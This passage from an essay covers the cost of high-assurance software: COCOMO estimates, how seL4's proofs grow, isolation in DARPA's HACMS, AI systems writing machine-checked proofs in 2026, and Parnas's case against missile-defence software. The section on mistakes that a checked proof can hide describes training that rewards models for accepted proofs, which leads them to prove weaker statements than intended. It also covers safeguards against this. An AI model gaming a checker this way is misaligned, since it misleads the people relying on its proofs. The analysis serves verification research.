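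| Boeing 777 | 4 million | Controlled process, strictest for the most dangerous functions | Occasional new versions, each needing approval |
| F-35 fighter | 175 times the F-16's | Controlled process and flight tests | Repeated upgrades in service |
| General-purpose operating system | Tens of millions | Review, tests, users' reports | Updates at least monthly |

Large systems can be assured, since airliners carry millions of lines of code and have a very good safety record. But the bigger systems rely on weaker methods. The largest proved program described so far, which controls track sections at Roissy airport, has 186,440 lines.

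There are four plausible explanations. The number of interactions between parts may grow faster than the number of parts. Proofs may grow faster than the statements they prove. Every change may require engineers to re-examine the assurance evidence. Or perhaps engineers only tried to assure systems that were simple enough for the methods to work.

### Interactions between parts

If any part of a system could affect any other and someone had to check every pair, the work would grow with the square of the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

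Feiler, Wrage and Hansson (2010), in *System Architecture Virtual Integration*, describe a model aircraft in which commands from the pilot's stick had to pass through the flight guidance system and reach the control surfaces within 25 milliseconds. The engineers added up the delays along the path and got 46 milliseconds. Most of the excess came from the intervals at which one section of the shared computer sampled its inputs. An engineer who checked each subsystem separately could easily have missed the delay.

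In practice, designers keep most pairs of parts from interacting, so costs grow much more slowly than the number of pairs. COCOMO II, a widely used cost model that Barry Boehm and his colleagues fitted to 161 software projects, estimates effort in person-months as

effort = 2.94 × S^E × M

S is the size in thousands of lines. M is the product of 17 multipliers for factors such as the programmers' ability. The exponent E depends on five ratings, including how familiar the work is and how thoroughly the designers settled the architecture. E ranges from 0.91 to about 1.23 and is 1.10 for a project with average ratings. With that exponent, doubling the size multiplies the effort by about 2.14, so each line takes 7% more effort.

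*The ROI of systems engineering*, which analyses the same 161 projects, reports that skimping on architecture made small projects 18% more expensive and very large ones 92% more expensive. Both figures probably come from the COCOMO formula, which raises project size, in thousands of lines, to an exponent. The worst architecture rating adds 0.0707 to that exponent, which multiplies the cost of a 10,000-line project by 10^0.0707, or 1.18, and that of a 10-million-line project by 10,000^0.0707, or 1.92. Few if any of the 161 projects can have had 10 million lines, so the figures are weaker evidence than they seem that interactions matter more as systems grow.

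AVSI's claim that the F-35's software took 300 times the effort of the F-16's seems to have a similar origin, because 175^1.10 is 293. AVSI also writes that effort rises "exponentially" with lines of code, but by its own figures effort grows only slightly faster than the number of lines.

One of COCOMO's 17 multipliers is for required reliability. It rises from 1.00 for ordinary software to 1.26 for software whose failure could kill someone, adding only 26% to the estimated effort. For a life-critical program of seL4's size, with everything else average, the formula gives about 3.3 person-years. The seL4 team spent roughly 14 person-years on design, programming and proof, excluding reusable tools. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) similarly estimates that formal verification costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering of embedded software.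 COCOMO's multiplier describes more careful ordinary development, which is much cheaper than proof.

### How proofs grow

The size of a proof depends on how much it has to establish. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) uses a sorting program as an example. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order and as long as the input, a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. To rule that out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. This makes the specification longer and the proof harder, even though the sorting code hasn't changed.

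*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) measured this growth in six projects that used Isabelle, the proof checker behind seL4. The study compared the size of the statement and the size of the proof for each of 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that a large proof builds on. Statement size was the number of distinct definitions needed to write the statement, including the definitions used inside those definitions. Proof size was the number of lines in the proof, including the proofs of any other lemmas in the project that it relied on.

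They then fitted a quadratic curve to each project. R² is the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The figures are from Matichuk (2018), *Automation for Proof Engineering*.

| Project | Lemmas | Lines of proof for the main result | R², all definitions | R², only definitions the proof uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, invariants | 2,790 | 32,214 | 0.845 | 0.937 |
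| seL4, refinement | 4,143 | 67,856 | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| seL4, integrity | 724 | 8,116 | 0.735 | 0.889 |
| seL4, confidentiality | 1,665 | 19,579 | 0.154 | 0.730 |
| JinjaThreads, a dialect of Java | 5,215 | 39,821 | 0.457 | 0.694 |
| SAT solver, a program for logic problems | 481 | 21,788 | 0.798 | 0.802 |

The last column leaves out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. This makes the biggest difference for seL4's confidentiality proof, where many statements mention large definitions unnecessarily.

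For the seL4 invariants, the fitted curve in that column is

lines of proof = 0.0433x² − 4.40x + 100

The statement of the main result has a size of 949. For a statement of that size, the curve predicts a proof of about 34,900 lines, close to the actual 32,214. For one half that size, it predicts about 7,800 lines, so doubling the size of the statement makes the proof about four and a half times as long.

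Matichuk's explanation is that verifiers have to check n properties against k lines of code, which takes about n × k lines of proof. A kernel with twice as much code and twice as many invariants has four times as many combinations to check. In other work on seL4, Klein and colleagues report that effort in person-weeks grew in proportion to lines of proof, with an R² of 0.914.

The study is better evidence for faster-than-linear growth than for an exponent of exactly two, because a quadratic curve with three adjustable coefficients can fit many relationships that bend upwards. The 15,018 lemmas also aren't independent data points, since a large lemma's proof size includes the proofs of the smaller ones it uses. And the adjusted measure needs a finished proof, so nobody can use it to predict the cost of a new one.

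*Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) repeated the analysis on a public collection of about 200 Isabelle projects. For about half of them, R² was below 0.5 or there was too little data. Fifty had an R² above 0.7, and the best fits were mostly for software verification. Even among those, the coefficient of x² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, a factor of about 300.

Comparisons between whole systems are just as uneven. microkerneldude reports that seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of handwritten proof, while CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has 1,400 and 95,000. If proof size grew with the square of specification size across systems, scaling up from CertiKOS would give seL4 almost 1.2 million lines of proof.

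The railway software seems to have scaled better. The Roissy track-section program has 2.2 times as many lines of Ada as line 14's safety software, and also 2.2 times as many proofs. The number of proofs isn't a direct measure of effort, but it grew roughly in proportion to the code. The reason may be that the B method is for simple programs without pointers, whereas almost everything in seL4 is connected to everything else. If so, proof effort grows quickly mainly when a program's parts are hard to separate.

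### From 10,000 lines to 10 million

At $400 a line, 10,000 lines of proved code cost $4 million. A program of 10 million lines is 1,000 times as large, and its cost depends strongly on the exponent relating cost to size.

| How cost grows with size | Cost multiplied by | Total | Per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | $4 billion | $400 |
| COCOMO II, exponent 1.10 | 2,000 | $8 billion | $800 |
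| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | $4 trillion | $400,000 |

The linear figure depends on the ten-millionth line being no harder to verify than the first, which is unlikely if that line can interact with all the others. The quadratic figure comes from applying a pattern found among lemmas, measured by their definitions, to whole programs, measured in lines. Klein and colleagues found that specification and code sizes grew in proportion across seL4's functions, but they warn that their studies measured different things and can't simply be chained together. Both figures are also extrapolations to a program a thousand times larger than the one the cost came from.

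The quadratic figure also assumes that nobody divides the program up. microkerneldude works out what division would save. If verifying a specification of size S costs S², then splitting it into k independent modules of equal size costs

k × (S/k)² = S²/k

Splitting the code into 1,000 modules of 10,000 lines each would cut the $4 trillion estimate to $4 billion. The gap between the linear and quadratic estimates is therefore what perfect modularity would save. No real system would save that much, because the modules need their own specifications and someone has to prove that they work together. microkerneldude doubts that division would help much with seL4 itself, and jokingly defines a microkernel as the "black gunk" left after removing the easy parts.

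Neither figure is a forecast, and both assume that people keep doing the work at today's wages. But they do suggest that when verifying a very large system, how separable its parts are matters more than how many lines it has.

### What a change costs

After a change, engineers need to know which parts of their old evidence still hold. Ward gives the example of an aircraft system that needs stronger encryption. Its computers exchange keys more often and send longer messages, which use more network capacity and power. The extra calculation also adds to the processor's load and may delay other tasks. One new requirement can therefore invalidate the evidence on network capacity, power and timing.

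The seL4 team's 2009 paper on the proof describes how much the effort of re-verifying the kernel varied from change to change. A new call that combined several existing ones took a day to write, and re-verification took less than a person-week. Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. They broke assumptions that the rest of the kernel relied on, so the team had to revise some invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

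The proofs have also grown more than fivefold since 2009, while the kernel has hardly grown. Most of that growth probably comes from new processors and security properties rather than from repairs, but each additional proof is another that a later change can break.

The Shuttle group kept its costs down by changing little at a time. Ogletree explains in *Space Shuttle GPCF* (2001) that testers could assume unchanged functions still worked, because earlier tests had covered them. Even so, a release took about 36 months from the first requirement to a version ready for a mission, and the group worked on several releases at once.

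GPCF was the largest change in more than a decade to the part of the software that manages payloads and other systems. It was five times the size of any set of maintenance updates to that part in the previous seven years. One module was three times as complex, by a standard measure, as any existing one. The group delivered GPCF two months late, and the code had more errors than expected when it reached the testers. The usual process still worked on this large change, but less well than on smaller ones.

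Airliner software has kept growing anyway. Ward reports that its size doubled about every four years, from 400,000 lines in the Airbus A310 to two million in the A330 and A340. Using COCOMO II, he estimates that 27 million lines would cost more than $10 billion, or about $370 a line, and treats that as the most a manufacturer could afford. He also claims that recertification is so expensive that operators work around design errors instead of having them corrected.

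Ward ran SAVI, an AVSI programme that tries to find mistakes by combining models of all the subsystems before anyone builds them. According to his figures, engineers introduce 70% of faults while setting requirements and designing the system, but find only 3.5% at that stage.

SAVI's estimates of the cost of finding faults late differ widely. AVSI's *SAVI Motivation* says a late correction costs 16 to 100 times as much as an early one. In an interview for SEI Podcasts (2018), Feiler puts the ratio at 300 to 1,000 and the saving from SAVI at 26.1%. *ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative* calculates the return from the rework that SAVI would avoid, so its result depends heavily on the cost ratio. All of these estimates come from people promoting the programme. It's fairly clear that late corrections are expensive, but the size of the extra cost is uncertain.

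### Choosing systems simple enough to assure

Selection certainly explains part of why high assurance has stayed with small, stable systems. seL4's designers shaped the kernel to make the proof manageable, and Heiser wrote in *seL4 kernel is formally verified* (2009) that verification was "out of the question" for any operating-system kernel that wasn't a microkernel.

Selection also affects the evidence about costs, because the Isabelle studies cover only finished proofs. If teams abandoned the proofs that were growing fastest, the true relationship between size and effort could be worse than the fitted curves show.

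But selection explains less about airliners. Flight control failures kill people, so regulators demand assurance however complicated the software is, and manufacturers pay for it. Selection also isn't really separate from the other explanations, because engineers chose small, stable systems largely to avoid the costs of interactions, long proofs and repeated verification. It matters as a separate explanation only if people could have assured larger systems at a reasonable price and nobody tried.

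### Isolating software that nobody can verify

The strongest counterexample is a large system whose safety depends on only a small part of it. If that part is verified and confines the rest, the other code can be full of bugs and change every week.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested this idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS. NICTA's *Proof Engineering* (2015) says the goal was to keep a team of hired attackers from being able to divert the programme's vehicles. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Klein and colleagues report that its mission computer ran on seL4, which separated critical functions such as flight planning from Linux systems containing older and proprietary code.

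The attackers had already broken into the original versions of the test vehicles. For the new design, they started with full control of a Linux system, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. They couldn't break out of it or disrupt the rest of the helicopter's computer. The helicopter also completed test flights on seL4. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attack doesn't prove security, and another team with more time might have found a way through. But the result is good evidence that the isolation worked in a realistic system whose Linux code alone was far too large to verify.

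The Shuttle's GPCF change used a similar idea without a proof. It let customers write payload software for an ordinary laptop, to a lower standard than flight software. A filter in the Shuttle's own computer had to approve any hazardous command from the laptop before it could reach the payload.

seL4's isolation protects each program's data and prevents other programs from taking away its memory without permission. A separate analysis of the longest time each kernel operation can take helps ensure that critical tasks get the processor soon enough. The proofs' usual limits on hardware, configuration and timing leaks still apply.

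Isolation does not make the confined software correct. Suppose a camera program on the helicopter's Linux system is allowed to send landing locations to the flight planner. If the program mistakes a pond for a field, the kernel will still deliver the wrong location. The planner could check the location against a map, but the map and the check would need assurance too. If no simple check can detect a bad answer, the planner has to rely on the camera program, and someone has to assure that program as well, however large it is.

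## What proof costs when AI systems write it

At seL4's prices, proving ten million lines of code correct would cost at least $4 billion, mostly in wages for rare specialists. Language models can now do much of this work. In 2026 they wrote many millions of lines of machine-checked proof, so historical costs are a poor guide to what a proof has to cost now.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

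Writing proofs is unusually safe to delegate to an unreliable author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The model starts from a theorem and proposes a proof step. The proof checker either rejects the step with an error message or shows what remains to prove, and the model uses that response to choose its next attempt. A thousand failed attempts use only computing time. Ordinary code has no equivalent checker, and a program can pass every test its author thought of and still be wrong.

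### From exercises to whole systems

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked off-the-shelf models to write programs and prove that the programs met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Much of the gap is probably because Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for most of the detailed reasoning, while a Lean proof usually has to spell it out, though the problems also differed. On the narrower task of pure verification in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

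Proofs about seL4 are harder because each one depends on many earlier definitions. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a system called AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems, or 52%, with up to 256 attempts at each. An earlier project, Selene, had reached 27% on a different sample. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example that human experts proved in three steps but neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.1 could prove unaided. The 52% may overstate what the models can do, because people had already chosen and stated every theorem, and because the seL4 proofs have been public since 2014 and the models may have seen them in training.

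In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (May 2026), Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues tested AI systems on seven specifications for key-value stores, which keep simple records on several servers. Two leading coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, succeeded on only two of the seven. The team's system, which develops the code and the proof together and learns from failed attempts, succeeded on all seven, at an average of 6.8 hours and $106 each. The team estimates that this is about 200 times faster than experts.

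The best comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes its verification using Claude Code agents. The proof covers the assembly code, the boot code, the compiled machine code and execution on several processor cores at once, none of which seL4's original proof covered. The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for each of seL4's 8,700 lines of C. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard formal description of the RISC-V processor, on which the proof relied.

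Two larger projects followed within weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's proofs about the code that encrypts messages in Signal.

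| Software | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof | Time | Some things it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel | The kernel keeps its invariants, and certain commands print only what they should | 1.6 million | 102 days | Whether programs keep making progress; leaks between programs |
| 123 libraries | 239 entry points never crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | A few weeks | Whether the results are right |
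| Signal's encryption library | Secrecy and authentication, down to machine code | 6.5 million | Four weeks | Parts not used in one-to-one messaging; low-level cryptography |

Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the line count for the libraries, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes their limits. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the Signal proof covers a small test program built around the library. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof assumes the low-level cryptography is correct. Anthropic and Google sell the models involved, but they have published much of the material for others to check.

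### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics offers a larger sample of what AI systems can prove. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers about one problem, the model solved roughly a tenth of the problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

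Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that those without a Lean proof could contain errors. The company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. This is only weak evidence that Lean keeps errors out, because all three depended on a single mistake, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains, and only about 290 of the 722 manuscripts had Lean code.

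Formal proof added fairly little time to the work on one of the hardest problems. The model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

Success in mathematics may not carry over fully to software. Mathematicians usually agree on what a famous conjecture says before anyone tries to prove it, whereas each program needs its own specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that software is much messier than mathematics and that training AI to verify it is harder.

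### Which costs remain

People still do much of the work of deciding what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan, were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. For Signal, human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Anthropic avoided much of this work by turning existing tests into theorems, but those theorems only rule out crashes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the other projects support it.

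The cost of writing code and proofs has fallen the most. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that 5.3 million of the 6.5 million lines in the Signal proof match the machine code to its formal description, tedious work that few people would want to do by hand. Cheap proofs can also save design effort. seL4's designers shaped their kernel to make it provable, while xv6 was written without verification in mind.

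AI systems will probably reduce the cost of validation much less than the cost of proof. A proof can't replace tests involving real sensors and real users, or the months NASA spent testing each Shuttle release on flight hardware.

Maintaining proofs is likely to take much less work. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code he had proved seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but it no longer passed the latest version of the prover. He put off the repair for years because it would have taken several days, then gave it to an AI agent. Ochem works for a company that sells proof tools, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole proof from one proof checker, Rocq, to another, Lean, which would have been an enormous job by hand.

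### seL4's proof at the new prices

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's post, puts seL4's proof at 20 person-years. That probably includes reusable tools, since verifying the kernel itself took about 12. Suppose that a quarter of the 20 years was specification work that people still have to do, and that the rest becomes a hundred times cheaper:

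5 + 15/100 = 5.15 person-years

The total falls by a factor of 3.9. At seL4's rate of about $244,000 per person-year, the new cost is about $1.3 million, or $144 a line. Even if the proof work were free, the total could fall only fourfold.

| Share of work that stays | Total falls by, if the rest is 10 times cheaper | If the rest is 100 times cheaper | If the rest is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
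| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The share of the work that people still have to do matters more than the exact reduction in the rest, and a quarter may be too high an estimate of that share. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich did all the human work on xv6 and spent all 102 days on it, they used about 0.56 person-years, less than 3% of the 20 person-years for seL4. This excludes computing costs, and the two proofs establish different things. xv6 also follows the familiar Unix design, so its specification was probably easier to settle than most.

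The saving could be larger for bigger systems. Matichuk's measurements suggest that the size of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves. If whole systems followed the same pattern, one with a specification ten times the size of seL4's would need 50 person-years of specification work and 1,500 of proof. Cutting the proof work a hundredfold would reduce the total from 1,550 person-years to 65, a factor of 24. This is speculative, and specification work may also grow faster than the system does.

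### Mistakes that a checked proof can hide

Training that rewards a model for accepted proofs can also reward it for proving something easier than intended. Xena gives the example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and could then find the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof succeeds. In about 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean formalisations, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

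One safeguard is to stop the prover from changing the theorem. DeepMind's system accepted a proof only if it matched the specification people had approved. The researchers also put two old bugs back into Signal's code, and both times the system proved the buggy version insecure, so the specification was strong enough to rule out at least those two bugs. By contrast, a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem, but they point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it prints.

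Proof checkers can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean that, in the summer of 2026, briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. An AI system that makes millions of attempts may be more likely than a person to stumble on such a bug.

The usual answer is to run the proof through several checkers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community confirmed it with several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that different versions of a checker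 are unlikely to share a bug. Knight and Leveson's experiment casts some doubt on that, but a checker with its own proof doesn't depend on other checkers making different mistakes.

*Keel* (2026) compares a proved checker with an unproved one on about 64 million deliberately altered proofs. The tests exposed at least five bugs in the unproved checker, while the proved one never crashed or hung.

The hardest objection to answer is that people may be unable to review what an AI system has proved. Someone has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it, even though nobody has to read the proof. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important definitions, and argues that the best evidence for them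 is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would usually have made the theorem false. A successful proof is less reassuring for software, where a specification that is too weak is easy to satisfy.

Signal's proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is 0.4% of the length of the proof, but three times the length of seL4's C code. A team can review that much, and later projects can reuse the processor description. But reviewers can miss mistakes in a specification, just as they do in code.

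### Proofs about code and proofs about neural networks

These results are about ordinary programs and mathematics, and a proof that involves a neural network may not show whether the network behaves well. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which language model produced a given reply. The proof would be valid even if the reply were false or harmful. The system's developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters, where it needed about 72 times the usual computation per GPU.

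Cheap proofs could still make the software around a neural network more reliable, such as the program that controls which files it can open. Proving that the network itself behaves well would require a formal specification of good behaviour, which cheaper proofs don't provide.

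## Whether software can be trusted at its first real use

Even a valid proof that software is correct depends on a description of the world, and sometimes nobody can check that description before the software's first real use. This is the first time the software operates in conditions that its tests could not reproduce, such as the first flight of a new spacecraft, the first attack that a missile defence system faces or, for an AI, the first critical try.

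### Three meanings of working the first time

People who say that software must work the first time may mean any of three things:

1. It has no defects.
2. It has no dangerous defects.
3. Nothing triggers a dangerous defect on that occasion.

Success on one occasion requires only the third. Suppose a program has 300 defects, six of them dangerous, and each of those six has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any one use. The chance that the first use goes well is

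0.999⁶ ≈ 0.994

So the program has many defects, some of them dangerous, but still has a 99.4% chance of working the first time. Its chance of working 100 times in a row is only 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%.

The first use is much riskier if it creates conditions that the tests never did. If a condition that is certain to occur triggers one of the six defects, as happened with the conversion error on Ariane 5, the first use will fail even if the other five never matter.

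Software can also succeed when nobody has good reason to trust it. The Shuttle's first flight went well even though its software contained four potentially fatal defects that nobody knew about.

### Parnas's case against missile defence software

In March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles with a network of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit. Software would have to coordinate the network, so the programme's managers convened a panel of computing experts.

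One of the experts, David Parnas, resigned in June 1985. He had spent over eight years working on software for military aircraft, and told the New York Times (1985) that he had no objection to weapons development in general. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). His main argument has six premises:

1. Nobody could know before the battle how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave. Software that aims weapons has to assume something about its targets, so it would probably contain subtle but fatal errors.
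2. The attacker would disable an unpredictable part of the network. Parnas had seen software cope with broken components only where failures were rare, independent and predictable from experience, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.
3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Even minor changes to aircraft software need flight tests, and bugs still appear in combat.
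4. The war would be too short for anyone to repair the program. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to correct software, and Parnas thought that only such corrections make software reliable.
5. The calculations would have strict deadlines, but nobody could predict the heaviest workload, so nobody could be confident of meeting them.
6. The software would be larger than any before it, and would connect many sensors and weapons whose own software kept changing.

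Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." His claim was about trust, so replying that the system might work would not have answered it.

Parnas also drew on his experience with a project that began in 1977, when two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing program with the best methods that academics recommended. They expected it to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. He found that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them. He also found that applying them well required experience with similar systems, and nobody had built anything similar to SDI.

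### The replies

The panel continued without him and published its conclusions as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It judged that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years. But it also called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem" and accepted that software complexity and reliability had inflexible limits.

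The panel proposed designing the weapons and the software together, with much looser coordination between the parts of the system. Each part would need simpler software, and the system would be more robust. Engineers could also use tests of small parts to infer how the full system would perform.

This answers Parnas's points about size and damage fairly well, but it doesn't solve the problem of unknown targets. Small tests predict how the whole system will perform only if its parts don't share a weakness. The plan was for at least three layers of defence, but they might have failed together, as Knight and Leveson's student programs did. For instance, all the programmers might have made the same wrong assumption about the warheads. The layers would have received somewhat different information, since light decoys separate from heavy warheads when they reach the atmosphere, but the last layer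 might then have had only 40 seconds to act.

Other supporters relied more on simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported plans for a National Test-Bed that would simulate battles to validate the system. The simulations would surely have found many ordinary defects. But the simulated missiles would have behaved as their programmers expected, so the simulations couldn't have shown how the software would handle missile behavior they hadn't expected.

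*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft by the AI researcher John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas had already answered this in his essays. The proved programs he had seen were all well under 500 lines, and without a specification for SDI that anyone could trust, he didn't know what a proof would mean even if he had one. His point about size is now badly out of date, since the safety software of Paris line 14 has 86,000 lines and reportedly worked from its first day. His point about specifications still holds, because a metro's engineers know its track and trains in advance, whereas SDI's engineers could not have known what the enemy would do.

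Supporters could also set a lower goal for the system. The Eastport panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but to discourage an attack by making its outcome less certain. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a report to Congress, estimated that a first version might destroy anywhere from a few warheads to a modest fraction of them. Deterrence only requires the attacker to fear that the defence might work, even if its owners don't trust it. That is a reasonable goal, but it falls far short of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which Parnas said nobody could trust software to do.

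The Office of Technology Assessment still expected dependable software to be a "formidable challenge", because realistic testing would be difficult. Its advisers included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which supported SDI, reports that the office also found a significant probability of catastrophic software failure, but disputes that finding. The United States never built the full system, so experience couldn't settle the argument. Parnas was probably right that nobody could have justified trusting the system Reagan asked for.

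### The launch attempt of 10 April 1981

Parnas mentioned that the wrong sequence of events had once kept a Space Shuttle on the ground despite extensive testing. He was probably referring to the first launch attempt. Garman, a manager in NASA's spacecraft software division, explained what had happened.

About 20 minutes before the planned launch, the crew switched on the backup program, and it could not synchronise with the four primary computers. The backup followed the flight by monitoring the data that the primary program requested from sensors. To guard against a faulty primary program, it ignored any data line on which a request came at an unexpected time. That morning, some requests came one cycle early, so it ignored two of the four main groups of lines.

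The problem had developed in several steps:

1. When engineers turned on the first primary computer, its program calculated a start time slightly in the future. It then scheduled almost all of its repeating tasks from that time.
2. For this calculation, the program needed the current time. It normally took the time from a queue of upcoming tasks, because four separate clocks would differ slightly and the computers might then disagree. At the first start-up the queue should have been empty, in which case the program used the clock.
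3. About two years before the flight, programmers added a routine that put an entry in the queue before the calculation. The program therefore used the queue instead of the clock, but the entry was close enough to the true time to do no harm.
4. About a year later, they slightly lengthened a delay in that routine to fix an unrelated problem. This moved the entry further into the future. Suppose the start time was 10 milliseconds away and the queue entry 11. The program would calculate 10 − 11 = −1 and treat the start time as already past.
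5. The operating system moved any task with a past start time to the next cycle. Nearly everything then ran one cycle late. A few tasks that the program scheduled separately ran on time, and so seemed early to the backup.

The lengthened delay created a 1 in 67 chance of the problem at each first start-up. At that rate, testers would have needed about 200 complete start-ups for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Most simulations skipped the full start-up because it was expensive, and the others could reveal the problem only if they included the backup or an accurate model of the telemetry system. The problem apparently appeared in a laboratory about four months before the flight. Garman explains that testers in such a case would be tempted to try again, would fail to repeat the problem, and could never be sure that the laboratory's equipment hadn't caused it.

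By Friday afternoon, engineers understood that the timing was set at start-up and would not change in flight. They could check it, and a restart would probably correct it. They hadn't been able to restart the computers that morning because the computers were helping to manage a fully fuelled vehicle. They restarted them on Friday night, and the problem disappeared. NASA launched the Shuttle successfully on Sunday, before anyone knew the exact cause. An IBM analyst found it about eight hours after the launch.

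The backup would have protected the crew if a defect had disabled all four primary computers, but it also made the system more fragile. Programmers had to change the primary program's timing to suit the backup, and those changes were one cause of the delay. Garman reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup made the Shuttle more reliable.

The flight shows that large real-time software can work at its first real use. It is much weaker evidence against Parnas's argument, because the flight faced no enemy and the software still contained fatal defects that nothing happened to trigger.

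### The last commands to Viking 1

The Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission. It was still sending pictures and weather data six years later, but its batteries were wearing out. On 19 November 1982, controllers sent it new instructions for discharging the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a fixed time, and they did not receive the next expected transmission.

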